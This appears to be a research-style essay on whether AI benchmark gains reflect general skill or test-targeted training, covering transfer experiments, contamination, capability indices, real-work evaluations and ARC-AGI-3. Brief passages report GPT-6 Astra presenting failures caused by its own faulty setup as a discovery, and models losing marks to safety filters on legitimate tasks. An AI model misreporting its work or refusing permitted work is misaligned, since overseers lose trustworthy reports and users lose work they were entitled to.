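Training on mathematics improved planning and hurt tool use in Qwen but had the opposite effects in Gemma, so results from one model may not hold for another. The Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, which may explain part of the difference.

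Fine-tuning again looked much worse, but its scores may exaggerate how much the models forgot. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on one science test, which is hard to explain by lost scientific knowledge alone. The test limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and the models had learned to think at length, so they may have reached the limit before answering.

### Six kinds of reasoning

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six domains. The domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables.

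Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain, while logic, simulation and tables each improved meaningfully only with training in that domain. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning in almost any domain might bring out abilities that a model already has in those subjects, but it has to build skill in the others.

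Their logic set included ARC-AGI puzzles along with ordering puzzles and other tasks. If the pattern holds for larger models, practice in mathematics alone should do little for ARC, and a sharp rise in an ARC score would suggest training on something closer to it. This inference is weak for today's models, which have seen far more varied material than Qwen2.5 had. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of ARC practice on other subjects, since ARC puzzles were only part of the set.

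Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that removing examples of unsuitable difficulty improved results in the training domain but reduced transfer to other domains. Developers who select training data to raise one score may therefore be giving up some improvement in other skills.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics problems in either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Their main test was OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 difficult mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 32 attempts.

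The original model solved 16 problems, and 23 after fine-tuning on puzzle solutions generated by a DeepSeek model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised the total to 29. A version with an added reward for unusual correct solutions reached 36.

The total more than doubled, which is good evidence of far transfer. Each stage's contribution is less certain, since ordinary reinforcement learning added only six problems. On HMMT, a set of 123 competition problems, reinforcement learning with the added reward gained about four problems in total over fine-tuning. The puzzle solutions also came from a stronger model that could do mathematics, so the small model may have learned that model's way of reasoning as well as how to solve puzzles.

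*SPIRAL* (2025) trained models through competitive games such as poker and looked for the same patterns of reasoning in their mathematics. The models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the game reasoning and 71% of the mathematics. They calculated expected values in 78% of the game reasoning and 28% of the mathematics, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems call for it. These figures show which methods are useful in both subjects, but they do not by themselves show that the models learned the methods from the games.

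### Two ways to mistake a gain for a new skill

Many of these experiments used Qwen models, and two studies give reasons to be careful with their results. In the first, on contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of MATH500 problems. The model could complete the rest word for word in more than half of them, while a comparable Llama model rarely could. Qwen could not do this for problems published after its release.

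Reinforcement learning can make a model recall memorized answers more often, and the resulting gain can look like new skill. Suppose a model saw a mathematics benchmark's problems and answers in pretraining but recalls each answer in only one attempt out of five. Reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems might raise that to four out of five. The score would rise by 60 points even though the reinforcement learning data contained no test questions, and the model may be no better at mathematics.

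The second study, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2025), replaced the rewards with useless ones. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by about 21 points, compared with about 24 for rewarding wrong answers and about 29 for rewarding correct ones. Models from other families gained little or nothing from the useless rewards.

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training amplified something Qwen already did, such as reasoning in computer code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead proposes that the training activated shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the training algorithm, which can make a model's most likely answers more likely, even when the rewards are random. These explanations can all be partly right.

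The random-reward control shows that most of the 29-point gain did not depend on the rewarded answers being correct. Without it, a researcher could have credited the whole gain to learning mathematics from correct answers. As a second check, Wu and colleagues generated new calculations that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, which is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something when it cannot rely on memory.

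The warning applies to some transfer results more than others. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the same mathematics training raised the MATH500 score by 12 points for Qwen and two for Gemma. Contamination is one possible reason for the difference, though Gemma also started with a higher score. Contamination is less likely to explain Kimi K2.7 Code's gains, because four of the six benchmarks it was tested on came out after Surge AI had collected the training data, and the original model it was compared with would share any simple advantage from pretraining. However, Surge AI did not run a random-reward control.

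### Why practice on one task might help with another

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for transfer. Training may make a model more reliable at things it could already do, teach it general habits such as checking its work, or teach it how to format its answers. These explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
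| Existing ability becomes more reliable | Give the original model many attempts at each problem | It eventually solves nearly everything the trained model can solve |
| General habits | Count the habits on untargeted tasks, then change the training to preserve or suppress them | Scores rise and fall with the habits |
| Answer format | Train a control copy on format alone | The control gains about as much |

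**Existing ability.** If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ independent attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Before training, Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen model solved 16% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and 90% within 1,024 attempts. The second figure includes problems the model rarely solves, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024. Training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score to 33% but lowered the 1,024-attempt score to 83%, so the model became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, which means the range widened.

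A high score from many attempts isn't always a sign of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, the original model reached 100%, which is almost no evidence of scientific ability. The measure is more informative for tasks such as programming or BoxNet, where lucky guesses are rare.

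Cheng, Huang and colleagues also describe how strengthening some methods can help on one task and hurt on another. In an idealised model, training keeps the strategies that worked on the training tasks and drops the rest. The chance of using a strategy that works on a new task then becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{kept and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{kept})}$$

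Suppose a model uses algebra in 50% of its attempts, exhaustive search in 30% and diagrams in 20%, and training keeps only algebra and search. Its success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) on a new task that only search can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that needs a diagram. This could explain why the same training helps some skills and harms others without teaching the model anything new.

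The real models behaved somewhat like this. Over 16 attempts per question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different methods before training and 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether those methods were new or just rare in the original model.

**General habits.** Maniparambil and colleagues counted reasoning steps in the mathematics answers of their puzzle-trained model. Fine-tuning on puzzles raised the average number of checks per answer from 0.1 to 4.0 and introduced backtracking, in which the model gives up an approach and returns to an earlier point. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of checks to 5.6 but cut backtracking by about 80%. Adding a reward for unusual solutions brought backtracking back, and the number of solved problems rose from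 29 to 36. This is better evidence that these habits help solve problems than the counts alone, since longer answers to harder problems would contain more checks anyway. It is not decisive, because the new reward may have changed other things too.

A model may also learn a useful method but fail to use it when a task looks unfamiliar. Pang and Wang (*Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a short program and its output, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. After training, the model worked backwards from the output in 85% of its answers and got about 90% right, even with programs it hadn't seen. With programs that changed the length of the text, accuracy fell to 6%. On the harder tests, the model mostly stopped working backwards and instead tried whole answers one after another until it reached its length limit.

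A hidden test drawn from the training distribution would have shown only the 90%. When Pang and Wang mixed in tasks with a single correct answer, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder tests, and its accuracy recovered substantially, though not fully. This happened even though the added tasks were less like the harder tests than the original training tasks were. Adding the right second kind of task may therefore improve transfer more than adding more tasks that resemble the test.

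Learning the expected answer format can account for large gains. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding Qwen only for using that format raised its MATH500 score by about 14 points, roughly half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Wang and Heckel's results with a small Llama model also fit this explanation, and it is the most natural one for much of the improvement on CoQA. It is a poor explanation for the gains in the large programming experiment, because the original Kimi model's failed attempts already passed most of the tests.

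To explain their results, Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted their models' internal representations. They reported smaller shifts after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. But on the non-reasoning tests the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though one model's score had improved and the other's had fallen by more than half. The size of a shift evidently doesn't determine whether it does harm.

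### From single domains to commercial training

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and trained them on one or two domains. AI companies may train much larger models on thousands of kinds of task at once. The small experiments may therefore overstate forgetting, since a company can keep training its model on the skills it wants to preserve. Xi and colleagues found that training on all five environments together gave consistently strong results across them.

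More variety does not always help. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports that success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though each environment contributed the same number of examples. *EnvFactory* (2026) found steady gains on a tool-use benchmark as the number of environments grew from 50 to 85, though later additions helped less. The studies differ in tasks and models, and neither tested anywhere near thousands of environments.

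Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also leaves out work that no program can mark. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and What to Reward?* that such training improved reasoning, but its gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from training on human preferences. Preference training on open-ended requests also brought large gains in reasoning and programming. Training the skills that are easiest to check automatically is therefore not necessarily the best way to improve other skills.

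When a company trains a model on almost everything, few untargeted tests remain for measuring transfer. The company could run the comparison that was missing for o3-preview, but leave out a whole family of tasks, such as every kind of grid puzzle, instead of 300 ARC puzzles. If a model trained without that family did nearly as well on it as a model trained with it, that would show far transfer under realistic conditions. The company could start with a smaller model trained on the same mixture of tasks.

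## Comparing scores with other benchmarks, paid work and open problems

Only a developer can train a second version of its model without grid puzzles. Outsiders have to work with published scores, but companies usually release a model with its results on a dozen or more benchmarks. If a developer prepared the model for one of these tests in particular, its score on that test may be higher than expected from its other results.

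### Predicting one score from the others

This check works only if scores on different tests rise and fall together, and for language models they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore typically predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI points out, though, that the correlations are high partly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

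The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this agreement into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles item response theory but uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

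where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, using only benchmark scores. The scale itself is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

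Ho and colleagues fitted their version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained an average of 81% of the variation. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. This length was not part of the index, but the capability number explained 85% of the variation in its logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. On its own, SWE-bench Verified predicted it less accurately than guessing the average would have.

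The difference between a model's actual score and its expected score is called a residual. The dispute over o3 provides an example. Epoch AI gives the ARC-AGI puzzles a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, and Epoch AI rates the released o3 at 147.1. Its expected score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.21 \times (147.1 - 145.4)}} \approx 0.59$$

The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting, 6 points below its predicted score. That gap is unremarkable, since the uncertainty in its rating alone allows expected scores from about 50% to 66%. The o3-preview model, which had trained on 300 ARC puzzles, scored 75.7%, 17 points above the same prediction.

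But the rating belongs to the released model, and o3-preview was a different one with a much larger computing budget. It is fairer to ask how capable a model would have to be for 75.7% to be the expected score:

$$C = 145.4 + \frac{1}{0.21}\ln\frac{0.757}{0.243} \approx 150.8$$

This is slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months after announcing o3-preview. So either o3-preview was generally about as capable as GPT-5, at least with that much spent on each question, or it was better at ARC than at most other tasks. To tell which, we would need its scores on a range of other benchmarks at the same budget.

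### Innocent outliers and invisible targeting

Even if o3-preview's residual really was 17 points, it would not be far outside the ordinary scatter. Epoch's model assumes that scores vary around the expected value $\mu$ with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the amount of noise in the benchmark. Epoch estimates this separately for each benchmark, starting from an assumption that a typical value is around 0.10. If ARC were typical, the standard deviation at an expected score of 59% would be about 10 points. Roughly one score in 24 would then be 17 points too high by chance. In a table of 1,324 scores, that makes about 55 of them, so anyone who goes looking for suspicious results will find some. The same residual means more when there was already a reason to look at that score, such as OpenAI's disclosure about the 300 puzzles.

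A model can also score higher than expected because it is good at the subject being tested. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images. A model trained on a great deal of real programming will score higher than expected on programming tests, and it will also be more useful to customers who need programming done.

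A model's strength in one subject can be large enough to look like test preparation. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee rates the model at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. On a benchmark with ARC's slope, the four-point gap between its mathematics and overall ratings would raise an expected score from 50% to 70%. It therefore helps to calculate the expected score from other tests of the same subject. If GPT-6 Astra scores higher than its overall rating predicts on every mathematics benchmark, it is good at mathematics. If it did so only on the benchmark that OpenAI put at the top of its announcement, preparation for that benchmark would be a better explanation.

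Targeting that leaves no residual is more troubling. If every developer trains on ARC-like puzzles and gains the equivalent of three points of capability on that test, the fitted difficulty of ARC will come out three points lower and every score will look normal. If one developer instead prepares its model equally well for all the benchmarks in the index, the model's capability rating will rise and again no score will stand out. Residuals can therefore reveal only selective preparation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and describes what it captures as the "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks". A model can acquire that propensity through general skill or through thorough preparation for the kinds of test that researchers like to write.

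### What remains after the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in the residuals. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. It gave every benchmark a similar positive weight, so it amounts to general capability.

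The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic work, such as operating a computer, and bad at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Many models had not taken every test, so the analysis filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models. This may have made the general factor look somewhat stronger than it is.

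A general factor has two possible causes, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in programming had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

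The difference matters for predicting how well a model will do work that no developer thought to train for. The index would be a good guide to such work in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would be a guide only to the kinds of task that developers had paid attention to. Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has seen follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training.

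A new video game comes reasonably close. Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that players have written about for nearly a decade, and its 2026 sequel. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively. So the model's skill did not depend entirely on having read about the game. But the two games are similar, so a model that had learned to play the first would have had an advantage in the second.

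### Training built around tests

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a case for the contingent view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wanted to explain why models that did well on hard tests could be unreliable in use. He gave the example of a model that fixes one programming error but introduces another, then apologises when the user complains and brings back the first.

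He suggested that reinforcement learning was partly responsible because developers must choose which tasks the model practises, whereas in pretraining they could use all the text they could get. A team that wants good results on launch day will be tempted to take ideas for tasks from the benchmarks. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, they will score well on benchmarks but do disappointing work.

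Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but to a greater degree, because developers collect every existing contest problem and then generate more.

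A person who spends the extra 9,900 hours practising has less time to learn to design software or talk to clients, but an AI developer can train a model in those skills too. The argument therefore depends less on how much a model practised than on whether the practice covered the rest of the job or transferred to it.

AI developers buy many training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic check. For example, a model might have to issue a refund in a copy of an online shop, and a program then inspects the shop's records. Surge AI, which used its own tasks in its transfer experiments, is one of several companies that build environments. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them over the following year. Epoch AI regards heavy spending on environments for particular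 industries as stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is, because a company whose models generalised well would have less need to buy environments for each skill.

A developer that buys a simulated insurance office probably wants to sell its model to insurers, so spending on environments isn't by itself evidence of teaching to a test. The benchmark part of Sutskever's claim needs evidence that the training tasks copy the tests, and such evidence is public in a few cases. NVIDIA's puzzle dataset has prompts that name ARC-AGI, and much of Surge AI's programming set shares its format with SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The largest companies haven't disclosed how much of their training looks like this.

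Mechanize, another company that builds environments, made the opposing case in 2025 that a sufficient variety of environments will produce general skill. It compared reinforcement learning with the history of language models. Developers used to train a separate model for each language task, until GPT-3 showed that one model trained on enough varied text could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects the same from training across thousands of environments instead of a handful. It has a commercial interest in this being true, but the precedent is real, and Epoch AI also mentions that plain text prediction overtook specialised systems. The controlled experiments on transfer are too small to settle the question.

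A middle position is that AI could improve at many tasks without gaining general skill. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to the number of tasks that developers can include in training. If there is none, progress could be wide, but developers would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. A user might not notice the lack of general skill until a job included a task that no developer had paid to train on.

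### Epoch's own work

Epoch tried to measure that difference by giving models work its own staff do. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that the models each had their own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

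The staff then graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements listed for that task. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%, but every piece of work in the evaluation would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

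The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. An automatic check would probably have passed the experiment, because the code ran and the numbers were right. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, put so much into one chart that readers could not follow it.

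Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means the average understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

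Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record index score of 174 for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better than GPT-6 Astra had in October, although its index rating was about five points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, whatever raised GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores did not help with this work.

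### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on a wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The Decoder reports that they came from 358 verified freelancers. Human evaluators compare the model's work on each project with a finished product by a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

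When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, while leading models were already solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. People who thought benchmark scores meant little often cited this contrast. The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The center also gave these models a stronger harness, so some of the increase came from the software around them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

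In 13 months, the best result rose from about 6 projects to about 99. Developers could hardly have achieved this by preparing for unrelated benchmarks. Either general skill improved or they began to train on freelance-style projects, and the second is becoming more likely. Once a company includes a test in its launch announcements, the test has the kind of stakes that distorted scores in the school district Koretz studied. The cost of human grading gives some protection, because a developer can't have people judge millions of practice attempts, but it can train another model to imitate the judges.

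### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares the different measurements. GDPx is another test, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. A dash means no score is given here.

| Model | ECI | Epoch's own work | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% (October) | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% (October) | about 21% | – |
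| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | – | about 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% (November) | – | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% (November) | 41.3% | 16.4% |

The index predicted performance on freelance work quite well. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had equal ratings and performed equally, and the model with the highest rating did best. Only the results on Epoch's own tasks differed greatly from its predictions.

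*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Fable 5.2 second on tasks obtained from 14 specialist companies to make the work realistic. The lead is worth only about six tasks, and safety filters caused both models to lose marks in some fields. Still, the result is evidence against the view, which a sceptic could take from Epoch's tasks, that OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 Astra for benchmarks. A model whose skill was confined to popular benchmarks would not be expected to lead a new and very difficult test.

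Chance could also explain the gap. If the November averages were based on about 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points, which is the size of the gap. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be about 10, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

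A long-standing difference in strengths is the best explanation. Epoch's tasks are agentic, with files, tools and a long brief, and Claude models stood out on this kind of work in the analysis of residuals a year earlier. The index also includes mathematics, where OpenAI's models have been strong. Two models with different strengths can have the same total score on the index but score differently on a test that covers only some of those skills. This can happen without either company targeting tests, though Anthropic may well have trained hard on office work.

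Even when every model fails to meet Epoch's standard, the failure may have more than one cause. The staff graded partly on house style and on knowledge that takes a new employee months to pick up, and few new employees would get everything right without asking a question. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence and finds that it matches human experts in much of what it does but is well behind them in places. He adds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They would also be harder to turn into tasks that a program can check, and so harder to train away.

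### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. Developers can train on tasks like Epoch's or on freelance projects, but no training set could have contained the solutions to problems that were still open.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach for much of the way, until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is hard to say how far either would have got alone.

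Another case involved less human help. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each with three parts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for solving it must take exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies with each fixed increase in the number of variables. In October, Anthropic published a faster method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis. Many published results had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated the literature would have treated it as true.

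Leaked answers and reworded questions cannot explain these results, and narrow competence of the kind at issue with ARC is a very poor explanation. A developer can generate a hundred thousand puzzles that resemble a hidden ARC puzzle because it knows what the rules tend to look like. But generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody knew what a proof would look like, so developers had no similar basis for generating training examples.

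Results on open mathematical problems are weaker evidence about skill outside mathematics. A computer can check whether a proof in Lean is correct, so developers can give a model as much practice at proofs as they can afford. The model can also use this check while working on an open problem, discarding thousands of failed steps and keeping the ones that pass. Epoch's tasks had no such check. When GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery, no program could reject the conclusion. The model had to notice the mistake itself, a habit that even a model that excels at mathematics could lack.

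Mathematics is a broad field, though. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory and 3-SAT to computer science, and the two have little in common beyond the need for proof. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. There is now very strong evidence that these systems can reason about unfamiliar problems in fields where answers can be checked. Claims about their judgment in research or design have to rest on other tests, which have given mixed results.

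Anthropic's success is also relevant to Claudiness. A year earlier, Claude models had been relatively weak at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI took as a hint that abilities are separate and that developers must invest in each one. The improvement could mean that general capability rose and mathematics improved as a result, or that Anthropic decided to invest in mathematics. The proofs are equally impressive in either case, but only the first explanation would be a reason to expect similar progress in fields that receive no such investment.

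Published successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because companies rarely announce the open problems their models failed to solve. This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether a model is likely to solve her problem, though it hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, since no number of lucky attempts would produce a correct proof of that size. To measure reliability, someone has to fix a list of problems in advance and count how many a model solves. Epoch AI maintains such a list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which its staff discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. Training a model solely to solve one of these problems would do little harm, because the developer would still have to solve it, and mathematicians would have the solution.

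## ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to resist targeted training

Benchmark designers can't rely on open problems to guard against test preparation, because they need to know what counts as success. ARC Prize tried to get similar protection with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games it released in March 2026. The hidden games are deliberately different in kind from the published ones.

### Why hidden puzzles stopped being enough

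The foundation suspected that leading models had been trained so heavily on ARC-like puzzles that hidden ones no longer tested adaptation. As evidence, its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours unprompted. Assigning ARC's ten colours to numbers at random has only a 1-in-90 chance of getting two given numbers right, so Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC material.

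Knowing the colour code can't by itself have raised Gemini's score, because a puzzle's rule works the same way whatever the colours are called. It is only a sign of exposure, which could have come from ordinary pretraining without any lookalike puzzles.

The colour code also doesn't show whether anyone at Google chose the material with ARC in mind. Only the company's records or staff could confirm that. For interpreting the score, though, intent matters less than the amount of practice.

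Some developers were aiming at ARC-AGI-2, the second version. ARC Prize counted 1,455 teams in its 2025 competition, and Poetiq's solver had commercial models write and correct a program for each puzzle. The Decoder reports that when an observer doubted whether this would transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was designed for general use. That may be true of the system, but by Poetiq's own account the ARC score came from a specialised tool.

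The foundation concluded that designers who want to test generalization must keep hidden tasks outside the distribution of anything they publish.

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but the allowed actions vary by game. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As in the earlier versions, the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic notions such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

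ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. Half of the hidden games are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the other half are for the competition. The foundation describes the public games as a demonstration rather than training material. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

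Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and $a$ the number the model took. The score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore earns almost no credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on up to 5.

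Suppose a model completes the first level in the same number of actions as the baseline, needs twice as many on the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = \frac{2.25}{15} = 0.15$$

The model has finished three of the five levels and scores 15%. Even at human efficiency it would have scored only 40%, because the two levels it didn't finish are the hardest and carry nine of the 15 points. The foundation's text limits a level's score to 115%, while its formula allows about 132%. The difference hardly matters, because although an unusually fast level can make up for a slow one, no game's score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

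ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games. It had ten members of the public try each one and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This rules out one of the main problems in retesting, that a model may fail because the task is impossible. But OpenAI estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester scored 48%, rather than 100%. Many people gave up on some games, and slower players lost marks on the levels they finished.

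### A harness that worked on one game and not another

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games. It then ran those harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game TR87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

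The model's weights stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the harness. The harness's builders had worked from three games, so scores on the other games show how well the software transfers. Xi and colleagues tested transfer in a similar way by training agents in one environment and testing them in four others.

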